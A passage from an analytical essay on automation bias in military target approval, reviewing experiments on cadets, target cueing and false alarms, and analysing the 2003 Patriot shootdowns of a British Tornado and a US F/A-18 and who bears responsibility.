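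The groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. The public sample came from nine countries. The cadets' own course director invited them to take part for a small amount of course credit, so they may have tried harder. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

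The two surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and chatbots came into wide use among students between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. But that knowledge might affect whether someone believes an algorithm. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about seven percentage points, while the matched public agreed by 27 points. West Point may have taught the cadets this skepticism, or they may have learned it from chatbots like everyone else. A new survey of civilian students would help to separate these explanations.

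Cadets did pay more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They switched nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing, while the public group switched about equally often either way. Kahn and colleagues regard this as evidence that cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advice was equally random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they could not test. Relying on such claims is sensible if the people who write them are honest and well informed, but it could be dangerous if a vendor or a headquarters overstates the test results.

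The evidence is firmer for a narrower kind of training, the lesson on automation bias that helped Skitka's students. It is still unclear whether four years at a military academy do more, or whether any advantage lasts in an officer who has spent years working with a system that is usually right.

### Advice on how many civilians to sacrifice

An approver may also have to judge how much harm to civilians a target justifies, which is not something they can look up. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied how advice affects this judgment among 62 US military cadets. For three months, as part of a course, the cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that helped with tasks such as checking targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

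The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill six million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill four million. Each cadet made a choice, read their assistant's advice to minimize total deaths, and chose again. The assistant then advised minimizing civilian deaths instead, and the cadet made a final choice.

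Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the initial advice, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the opposite advice. Sixteen of the 30 ended up with their original choice. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) and ten of the 21 with a human adviser (48%) changed their choice after the initial advice. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. Some cadets with a robot adviser objected to its role, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Few cadets in either group said they had simply followed the advice.

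There was no correct choice, so Tossell and colleagues could not count errors. They also had no group that chose three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers kept asking. The second recommendation was also closer to what many had wanted at the start. Still, the weight many cadets gave to civilian lives depended partly on which consideration the adviser had just raised. A targeting system that displays one estimate prominently might have a similar effect, but the researchers did not test that.

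Kahn and colleagues describe their West Point results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The robot study, published about six months earlier, also used cadets but measured persuasion, not error. Paul Lushenko published an experiment on trust in AI within the US military in 2025, but Kahn and colleagues describe his work as showing trust in AI in theory. Neither study measured how often people followed wrong advice that they could have checked, so neither contradicts the claim if automation bias is defined that narrowly. An older experiment that gave soldiers unreliable cues or recommendations would contradict it, even if the experiment used another name for the effect. The claim also covers only students in training, and Kahn and colleagues call for tests with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers.

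### Why the results differ

The experiments whose tasks had a right answer look less contradictory when their rates refer to the same thing. The next table shows estimates of how often people switched answers when the advice disagreed with them. For the aircraft task, the estimates are double the published rates because they assume that half the advice disagreed and that almost nobody switched when the advice agreed with them.

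| Participants | Could they check the advice? | Switched when the advice disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a robot (Holbrook and colleagues) | No | 58% |
| Adults online with a virtual robot (Holbrook and colleagues) | No | 67% |
| Adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn) | In the easier rounds | about 46% |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | In the easier rounds | about 28% |

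The estimate for cadets is based on an overall switching rate of 14 percent. Elsewhere, the same paper reports switching rates of 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for the matched public. These are about half the rates in its summary tables, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The two groups that had no means of checking switched most, which fits the idea that accessible evidence protects people. But the experiments differ in so many ways that this comparison is weak. Horowitz and Kahn allow a better comparison within a single experiment. Their harder rounds hid a feature completely and allowed less time, yet respondents switched only about three and a half percentage points more often than in the easier rounds. Judging by the practice scores, many respondents could not use the visible evidence, which may be why it made so little difference.

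Extra time seems to help only when there is something to examine. Participants in the robot experiments had unlimited time to decide and switched more often than people who had ten seconds to identify an aircraft. The way the researchers presented the adviser may also have mattered. The robot said it was fallible, but it explained the task, agreed with the participant in a practice trial and repeated its opinion just before the decision to fire. In the aircraft task, the advice appeared as a sentence on a screen.

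Studies of AI advice often disagree in this way. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and found that some report automation bias while others find little or none. They blame poorly described tasks, studies without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. The last criticism applies to all the experiments here, since none tested people who approve engagements for a living. The participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which some researchers propose as a remedy for automation bias. Approvers who see the machine's recommendation first may therefore defer to it more often.

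## Experiments on imperfect automated target cueing

In the drone and aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A soldier whose headset or sight marks possible targets sees the machine's answer first, as an arrow, a box or an icon drawn over the scene. Human factors researchers call this automated marking of places or objects for a person to inspect *target cueing*. The US Army and Navy have funded much of the research on it.

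### What a cue does to a search

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, begin with a simple model of an unaided search. Someone looking for one object among n similar ones inspects them one at a time and, on average, finds it after half of them. The search therefore takes

a + nT/2

seconds, where T is the time needed to inspect and reject one object, and a is the time needed to confirm that the right object really is the target and to respond. A cue that is always right shortens the search to a + T, because the person inspects only the marked object.

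In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, a perfect cue cut the average search from ten seconds to five. The estimates were 4.6 seconds for a and about a third of a second for T, so with the cue, people spent nearly all their time confirming and responding. An engagement approver has to contribute during that confirming time, because the cue removes the rest of the search, in which a person might have noticed something else.

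A cue seems to change where people look but not how well they see. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) reached this conclusion in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* by tracking the eyes of people searching for a letter T among Ls. If the same is true of tanks, a soldier who looks at a cued object has no better evidence about it than one who found it unaided.

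But the mark does give the soldier a reason to lower the criterion, just as a machine's good record did for the hypothetical operator with a d′ of 1.7. If five out of six marks are correct and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that operator should lower the criterion from 0 to −0.95, and would then accept 54 percent of wrongly marked objects instead of 20 percent.

### A more dangerous target beside the marked one

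Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, measured how much a cue draws attention away from the rest of the scene. Eight civilians and eight Army personnel wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and sat in a room with hilly terrain displayed on its walls. They searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines while pressing a button at intervals to jam an enemy signal. An arrow, which was always accurate, pointed them to every tank and half the mines, but never to a soldier.

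In one search in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device near a tank or a soldier, and the arrow never pointed to it. The researchers had told participants that reporting the device took priority over the other targets, and had made it stand out more from the background.

Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They reported the nuclear device, the most dangerous target, 72 percent of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53 percent of the time when it was near a marked tank. The arrow made the search for mines much faster but made no significant difference to how many mines people found.

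Yeh and colleagues explain the misses as *cognitive tunneling*, in which the cue holds attention on one place. A simpler possibility is that each search ended when the participant reported one object. An arrow that led straight to the tank left little time to notice anything else, whereas someone looking for an unmarked soldier had to scan more of the terrain. The tank and the soldier also looked different, which may have affected how easily people saw the device beside them. Either tunneling or ending the search early could cause an approver to overlook people next to a marked vehicle on the screen.

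Less reliable cues seem to hold attention less strongly. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets beside a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) describes a related experiment in which 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either always or 75 percent of the time.

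The type of display may also matter. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared helmet displays, which clutter the view, with handheld ones, which make soldiers look back and forth. Warden and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind in which soldiers used a cue that was 85 percent reliable. The helmet arrow helped more than the handheld display when the cue was right, but did more harm when the cue marked something that was not a target.

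Soldiers followed wrong cues in one of these experiments, which took place about two decades before the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues. Kahn and colleagues claim that their study was the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. That is true only if automation bias means following a wrong recommendation about what an object is and excludes being misled about where to look.

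### An arrow that points to a look-alike

Warden and colleagues gave 56 psychology students a HoloLens 2, a headset that draws images over the real world, and had them search a room for one of 48 objects built from toy blocks. Before each search, they studied a picture of the object for five seconds. They then searched unaided or with one of three aids: a green arrow that pointed to the object, a small map that highlighted its position, or an icon that kept the picture of the object in view.

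The aids were always right for half the students. For the other half, each aid was wrong in two of 12 searches. In those searches, the object in the picture was not in the room, and the arrow or map led to a similar-looking object that differed in, for example, color and shape. The correct response was to report that the target was missing. The researchers had warned these students that the aids might not be perfectly reliable.

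With the arrow, students answered correctly 89 percent of the time when the aid was right and 13 percent when it was wrong. With the icon, the figures were 80 and 43 percent. One sentence in the paper gives 57 instead of 43, but the paper also reports an error rate of about 60 percent, which fits the lower figure. Students took longer when the aid was wrong, which suggests that at least some of them had doubts.

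Unaided students were right in 65 percent of their searches, compared with 13 percent for students given the wrong arrow. Some of that difference probably reflects a harder task, because the target was present in most of the unaided searches, and noticing that a look-alike has replaced the target is probably harder than finding the target.

Warden and colleagues had expected the arrow to mislead people most because it seems to be part of the real world. Their results don't support that explanation well. The map stayed in a fixed place on the display, and people had to work out where in the room its highlighted spot was, yet students did almost as badly with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow. Both cues, though, showed people where to look.

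The icon never gave false information. Even when the target was missing, it accurately showed the object the student was supposed to find, so the student could compare the picture with what they saw, feature by feature. Students using the arrow or the map had to rely on memory. The icon's advantage therefore supports the first of the four conditions, that an approver needs evidence besides the machine's verdict. However, students with the icon were even slower than those with no aid.

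### When the pair does worse than the cue alone

Warden's figures can show whether a person and a cue together do better than either alone. Suppose students make 600 searches, and the cue is right in 500 and wrong in 100.

| Who decides | Correct when the cue is right (of 500) | Correct when the cue is wrong (of 100) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | — | — | 65% |
| Arrow alone, followed every time | 500 | 0 | 83% |
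| Student with the arrow | 445 | 13 | 76% |
| Student with the icon | 400 | 43 | 74% |

The student with the arrow does better than the student alone but worse than the arrow alone. Compared with following the arrow every time, the student gains 13 correct answers by catching wrong cues and loses 55 by rejecting correct ones. Someone who knew how often the arrow was right and combined that perfectly with their own evidence could not do worse than the arrow, because they could always follow it.

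The person may still be worth keeping, because the calculation treats all errors as equal, and a commander may think it much worse to attack the wrong object than to miss the right one. If all 55 lost answers were refusals, the student would be worth keeping if a wrong attack was more than about four times as bad as a missed target (55/13 ≈ 4.2). Some of the 55 may have been selections of a different wrong object, which would raise that figure.

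Students with the arrow and students with the icon were right about equally often overall, but those with the icon caught more than three times as many of the wrong cues. This difference matters most for an approver, and a test that reported only overall scores would not show it.

### Marked houses and unmarked tanks

A target recognizer gives each object a score and marks those above a threshold. If the designer lowers the threshold, the system misses fewer targets but marks more non-targets, so it becomes *false-alarm-prone*. Raising the threshold makes it *miss-prone*. The threshold is the machine's own criterion, so moving it does not change the machine's sensitivity.

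In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared systems that miss targets with systems that raise false alarms. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland, with no time limit. A tank icon floated over each object that the system had supposedly recognized as a tank. For one group, the system's only errors were leaving tanks unmarked, and for the other, its only errors were marking houses as tanks. The system's reliability varied from 25 to 100 percent over the session.

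Participants coped well when the system left some tanks unmarked. They searched for longer as it missed more tanks, and never did worse than they had without any marks. The group whose system wrongly marked houses missed more tanks than they had without marks, even though every tank had an icon over it. This happened even when the system made relatively few errors, and the effect was larger for distant tanks. Across the experiment, this group was more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group with unmarked tanks. They also spent less time on each picture as the false marks increased, and Monfort and colleagues think they may have given up.

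The comparison between the groups is flawed because the marked houses took the place of tanks. When the system was 25 percent reliable, the group with marked houses had nine tanks to find and the other group had 36. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which could account for some of the difference between the groups' results, although this explanation is weaker when reliability is high and the numbers of tanks are similar.

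The flaw also makes it hard to say whether the false marks changed people's sensitivity or their criterion. A person who has merely grown suspicious of the marks should click on fewer tanks and fewer houses. The group with marked houses clicked on fewer of the tanks, but a larger share of their clicks were wrong, which suggests they had become worse at telling the two apart. But the share of wrong clicks also rises automatically when there are fewer tanks to click on. To calculate d′, researchers would need to know how many of the houses people clicked on.

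Other studies differ on whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley argued in 2007 that false alarms are worse because they are conspicuous and annoying, according to Monfort and colleagues. Two other studies found that false alarms and misses did about equal harm, and a few found that people trusted a system prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. In a 2011 study by de Visser and Parasuraman, a system that missed as many as 70 percent of targets still helped people. The answer probably depends on the task. A tank that the system fails to mark is still easy to see in an open field, but someone who can't watch the scene and has to rely on an alarm can't catch a miss by looking.

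False alarms can also interfere with a person's other work. In a dissertation on cockpit alerts that warn of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms made people worse at steering and at a memory task they were doing at the same time. Alerts that showed how likely a conflict was did not solve the problem. A Patriot operator who is also handling radio calls could lose track of the calls in the same way.

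An approver can refuse a wrong mark, but a missed target may never come up for approval. A designer who lowers the threshold so that no missile gets through gives the approver more wrong recommendations to catch. Monfort and colleagues mention sensors in development that would let soldiers adjust the threshold themselves. They worry that soldiers would lower it too far and end up missing more enemies, because missing an enemy seems more dangerous than checking an extra mark. Participants in their experiment rated the two kinds of system as about equally trustworthy, so soldiers may not notice the harm.

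### "Friend" and "unknown"

Some aids identify friendly troops rather than targets. In one design, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal to the person in the rifle's sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If the device gets an answer, the aid reports a friend. Otherwise the person is "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed.

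*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a test in which twelve military police soldiers fired real rifles at targets that represented friends and threats. They used an identification aid that was right either every time or 60 percent of the time, and wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. As the researchers had expected, both the goggles and the aid's reliability made a significant difference. The test is closer to combat than a search for toy blocks, but the sample was small.

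Signal detection theory suggests that telling soldiers how often an imperfect aid is wrong would help them use it properly in only one respect. Suppose that friends and enemies are equally common, and that the aid never labels an enemy a friend but fails to recognize one friend in three. The soldier never shoots at anyone the aid labels a friend and judges every "unknown" by eye, with a d′ of 1.7, treating shooting a friend and failing to shoot an enemy as equally bad.

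| What the soldier believes | Criterion for an "unknown" | Friends shot (of 100) | Enemies spared (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no aid | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly, that the aid fails to recognize one friend in three | −0.65 | 14 | 7 |
| Wrongly, that it fails to recognize one friend in ten | −1.35 | 23 | 1 |

The criterion in the second row is −ln(3)/1.7 because the aid labels three enemies "unknown" for every friend. A soldier who overrates the aid assumes ten enemies for every friend and shoots more friends than a soldier with no aid. Telling this soldier the true ratio would save nine friends in 100 but leave six more enemies unshot.

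But knowing the rate doesn't help the soldier work out which "unknown" is a friend. If a better sight raised d′ to 2.6, a soldier who overrates the aid would shoot about 11 friends in 100, fewer than a correctly informed soldier with the ordinary sight would. With these invented numbers, a better sight would protect friendly troops more than accurate information about the aid would.

A general warning seems to do little. In Warden's experiment, students warned that their aids might be wrong took no longer overall than those whose aids were always right, and most of them still followed the wrong arrows. But the warning did not include an error rate, so they couldn't have known how much to adjust. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and that their gauges were always right, but they often followed the aid anyway.

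People's stated trust in an aid is a poor guide to how much it affects them. Monfort's participants never reported trusting the marks more than themselves, yet those who saw marked houses still missed more tanks than they had without marks. To find out whether soldiers have taken in an aid's error rate, researchers can instead measure whether the soldiers' criterion for shooting changes. If a soldier is as ready to shoot an "unknown" with an aid that fails often as with one that rarely does, telling the soldier the error rate has not worked.

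### Scripted errors and real recognizers

The older findings have held with newer equipment. Warden and colleagues used a commercial headset 25 years after Yeh and colleagues simulated one, and again found that the more useful cue harmed performance more when it failed.

Results could still differ with a machine-learning recognizer, because researchers created the errors in these experiments. Warden and colleagues chose look-alikes because they thought a machine-learning system might confuse similar objects. Monfort and colleagues marked houses as tanks, an error that few people would make at close range. The advice in the robot and West Point experiments was random.

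A trained recognizer may make both kinds of error, and they would call for different safeguards. An approver who looks closely at a marked house can refuse it at once, so time and a clear image matter most. An approver faced with a look-alike needs something to compare it with, such as a reference picture or a report from another source. Researchers could find out which need is greater by running a real recognizer on real imagery and having soldiers judge its mistakes. They would also learn whether soldiers tend to misidentify the same objects as the recognizer, in which case even a careful second look would catch few of its errors.

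## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The errors that Patriot crews faced during the 2003 invasion of Iraq occurred in combat, not in an experiment. On March 22, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Soldiers call the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces *fratricide*.

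The two shootdowns account for 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three incidents in 12 engagements because it includes a US F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to his aircraft. Nobody approved a Patriot launch in that case, so two in 11 is the better figure for judging approvers.

The public evidence on the two cases is uneven. The British published a summary of their inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. The US Army's reports are classified, and outsiders know them mainly through Hawley, who read them when he studied the shootdowns for the Army in 2004. Evidence on the F/A-18 also comes from press accounts of a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, and from the work of a television reporter who had lived with the battalion involved.

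### A descending Tornado and a silent transponder

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected the Tornado as it descended toward its base in the middle of the night. Their display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They sent an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. When no answer came, they fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

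The crew's IFF query gave them little independent evidence, because the Patriot software had already used the lack of an IFF response as one of its criteria for classifying the track as a hostile missile. The other criteria concerned the object's flight profile. The programmers had made them broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, so a Tornado starting its descent met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

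The transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have displayed the fault. Ground staff had checked its encrypted mode before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery could not query the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes.

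The crew also had little outside information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Such isolation was not unusual. The Defense Science Board (2005) wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

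Accounts differ on how much time the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds. Neither explains the difference. The minute may run from when the track first appeared, and the ten seconds from when the crew had to commit. The British board had witness statements from both countries, so its figure probably deserves more weight.

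If the crew did have a minute, they could have waited for part of it. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have risked their own lives if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also focused on recognizing generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

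The Army had reason to know that this trust was excessive. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley, this information was not included in operators' training or procedures. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that crews in the Patriot tests would have shot down friendly aircraft if they had fired real missiles. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002.

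### A second look that became a launch

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a second look at each track before the system could fire. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. The arrangement was meant to work like approval by consent, but the software was still set for approval by veto, so consent consisted of the order to return launchers to ready.

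On April 2, White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command post. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's summary of the sequence. The command post also designated the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected it and concluded that the missile was heading for its position and the unit it was defending. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the track was a missile.

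The tactical director, the officer controlling the battalion's engagements, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the software engaged the track as soon as a launcher became available. Hawley thinks that the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The Post instead reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, and it mentioned no misunderstanding.

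Hawley writes that there was no ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The battery fired the PAC-3, a type of missile with its own seeker, which switches on as the missile nears its target. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked on to the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

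Central Command, however, said that the operators had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile. The two explanations may be compatible. According to Ding, several Patriot radars that are close together and following the same aircraft can generate a false ballistic trajectory, which operators called a ghost track. The physicist Theodore Postol had similarly suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries picked up one another's signals and the software matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. Postol also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had changed course considerably to reach the jets.

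*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the best public description of the display. Riggs had been with the battalion in Kuwait before the invasion but left before the shootdown, and he relied on unnamed sources for that night. They told him that the track had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo Battery, the unit that fired. The radars also showed friendly aircraft in the region. An operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone did.

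Riggs's account is evidence against the idea that these soldiers trusted the system blindly. In the weeks before the invasion, he watched them struggle with false missile tracks. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst into the operations center shouting at them not to shoot, and the soldiers said they had nearly fired on an F/A-18. One officer reported the problem to higher command every day, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The decision to put launchers on standby also suggests doubt. But according to Riggs's sources, the track on April 2 did not look like any of the earlier false ones.

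### When radars agree for the same wrong reason

How much weight an approver should give the reports from two batteries and a command post depends on whether their errors were independent. As an invented example, suppose that half the tracks like this one are real missiles, and that a second radar displays 90 percent of the real ones. If a false track appears on the second radar only 10 percent of the time, a second report raises the chance of a real missile from 50 to 90 percent. But if interference between the radars puts a false track on both screens 90 percent of the time, the second report leaves the chance at 50 percent. An officer who did not know about the interference could reason well and still become much too confident.

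Riggs cites an Army report that a Patriot battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. According to the report, sharing this information could have reduced the problem. Echo Battery had learned about false tracks on its own, but the crew could not have learned from this alone that agreement between radars was weak evidence.

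### The four conditions

The next table compares the two cases against the four conditions for holding an approver responsible. In the F/A-18 case, the approvers are both the operators at Echo Battery and the tactical director, because the launch depended on all of them.

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence other than the machine's verdict | Almost none within reach | Speed data behind a tab; reports from other radars, probably with the same error |
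| Ability to tell a right recommendation from a wrong one | Little training on false alarms | Experience of false tracks, but reportedly none like this one |
| Time and attention | About a minute, or under ten seconds | Seconds |
| Power to refuse | Yes, though training favored firing | Yes, but the director apparently did not know which order amounted to consent |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado clearly lacked the first condition. They could have waited for the flight path to change, but they had no reason to expect that waiting would help. The F/A-18 case is harder to judge because the operators could have called up the speed data with one key press. Riggs's sources imply that they had no time to use it, so the data was probably not accessible by Jovchevski and colleagues' standard.

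The data also might not have helped. If the interference had created a false trajectory, the tab might have displayed a matching speed, and an approver who checked would have seen a fast object on a ballistic path. Riggs assumes that the tab would have shown that the object was an aircraft.

The tactical director was in a similar position to John, who thought the treadmill button was a light switch. An approver who mistakes an airliner for a missile still knows that a weapon will fire, but if Hawley is right, the tactical director did not. He could have refused by saying nothing, but he apparently did not realize that he was making the decision. Some philosophers treat dormant knowledge as enough for blame, and for them it matters whether he had forgotten how the modes interacted or had never learned it.

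The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley writes in the Armed Forces Journal that it has the same effect as standby without the drawback. In the meantime, the Air Force had barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. A ballistic missile usually arrives too quickly to get that approval, so the batteries were effectively out of the war, but Iraq fired no more missiles at them.

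### Boredom, panic and lost skills

The Army Research Laboratory began its study after Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked how to establish vigilance at the proper time. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." His concern about a lack of vigilance among operators gave the study its name, the Patriot Vigilance project.

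The minute of panic fits the two cases better than the hours of boredom. Both crews saw the track and acted on it promptly, which is a commission error, and none of the public accounts describes an operator who failed to notice a symbol. Boredom may still have left the crews with a poor picture of the surrounding traffic before the alert, but no published finding establishes that it did. Hawley interprets the panic as a scramble to get back into the loop and rebuild situation awareness in seconds.

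According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained Patriot control officers for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to maintain situation awareness had atrophied. The Defense Science Board thought that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to skies full of coalition aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

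### The dispute over the reprimand

An Army board of inquiry later recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. The board held that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles. Hawley calls this *hindsight bias*, judging what people should have known by what became clear only afterward. He also argues that the crews in both cases did what they had been trained to do, in a command climate that encouraged it.

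These are separate arguments, and the second is stronger for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules and training, and Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, training to trust the system does not explain why the tactical director gave an order without realizing what it would do. Someone could reply that the Army had improvised the standby arrangement within days and that nobody had practiced it.

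Whether the charge of hindsight bias holds depends on what the director could see in the seconds after launch. Riggs offers some support for the board by describing another Patriot crew that held fire the same night. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's display changed the symbol for the other F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Officers there were ordered to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and found a reason not to fire. However, Alpha Battery was farther from the front and had more time, and its crew did not face a missile predicted to land on them. Without the classified record, nobody outside the Army can tell whether the director had comparable data in time.

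The board's position is also in tension with the Army's criticism of itself. According to Hawley, the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns concluded that Patriot was too lethal to entrust to crews with such limited training, and criticized that training for emphasizing rote drills over judgment. If the inquiry was right, the officer may have lacked the ability that the reprimand presupposed. A defender of the board could say that an officer who commands lethal weapons has a duty to learn what his orders do, even if his instructors didn't teach him.

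Central Command took no disciplinary action. More than 20 months after the shootdown, its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that none was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures, but gives no details. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

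### Ding's case against the developers

Ding places the main fault much earlier than the board or the crews' trainers do. He argues that the Pentagon bought the software through a *waterfall* process, in which engineers set the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system in sequence. Operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. This process can produce confusing displays and leave hazards undiscovered or uncorrected.

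Ding contrasts this explanation with two older ones. Under Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*, systems with many interacting parts and little slack inevitably fail in unexpected ways. Researchers who study *high-reliability organizations* argue that well-run organizations with experienced staff can prevent such failures. He thinks both theories give too little weight to decisions that contractors and procurement officials make before soldiers use a system.

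The Tornado shootdown supports Ding's argument well. Testers had already found that the software could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. The broad classification criteria were also a design decision. Ding suggests that engineers who worked with operators earlier might have built criteria that a unit could adapt to the missiles an enemy actually had.

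He concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory of normal accidents better, because interference between nearby radars was hard to foresee. The interference probably was hard to foresee when engineers designed the system, but less so by April 2003, after the experience in Jordan and Kuwait. By then, someone needed to tell the crews about it, and the failure to do so was more one of communication within the Army than of software development.

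Ding's theory does not cover other contributing factors. A different way of writing software would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or delivered the battery's missing radio equipment. Raytheon's spokesman made a similar point to MIT Technology Review, citing the Defense Science Board's finding that two of the main shortfalls, in identifying friendly forces and in situation awareness, went beyond Patriot. Raytheon had an interest in making this point, but the finding came from the Board. Caplin (2004), then a British defense minister, also told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause.

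Ding relies heavily on Hawley's account of Patriot's development, so the two are not independent sources. Hawley puts much of his hope in expert operators, while Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk substantially, because they would still have had little time and information. The Tornado shootdown supports Ding's view, since an expert in that van would also have seen a silent object heading toward the radar. Alpha Battery's restraint suggests that operators can sometimes catch such errors when they have time to look at the data.

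Ding's comparison case, an airlift-planning program that the Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, worked well after developers built it in short cycles with its users. But planning flights is very different from identifying missiles, and one success cannot show that the same method would have saved either aircraft. If Ding is right about the cause, the approvers failed to meet the four conditions largely because of decisions by people who did not operate the system.

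### Learning from shots that went wrong

The shootdowns provide evidence that the experiments cannot. Trained soldiers, with their own lives and others' at stake, acted on wrong classifications, and a safeguard designed to add human judgment helped to cause a launch. The cases also revealed failures that no experimenter had thought to simulate, such as an order with a hidden meaning. Two counterexamples are enough to refute a claim like "a person in the loop will prevent mistaken launches".

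The cases are much weaker evidence of how often approvers fail, because investigators examined them only after something went wrong. Nobody held a comparable inquiry into what the operators understood in the nine engagements of real missiles, and an operator who approved everything would have done just as well in those. Even if the 11 engagements were a random sample of all such engagements, the true share of mistakes could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

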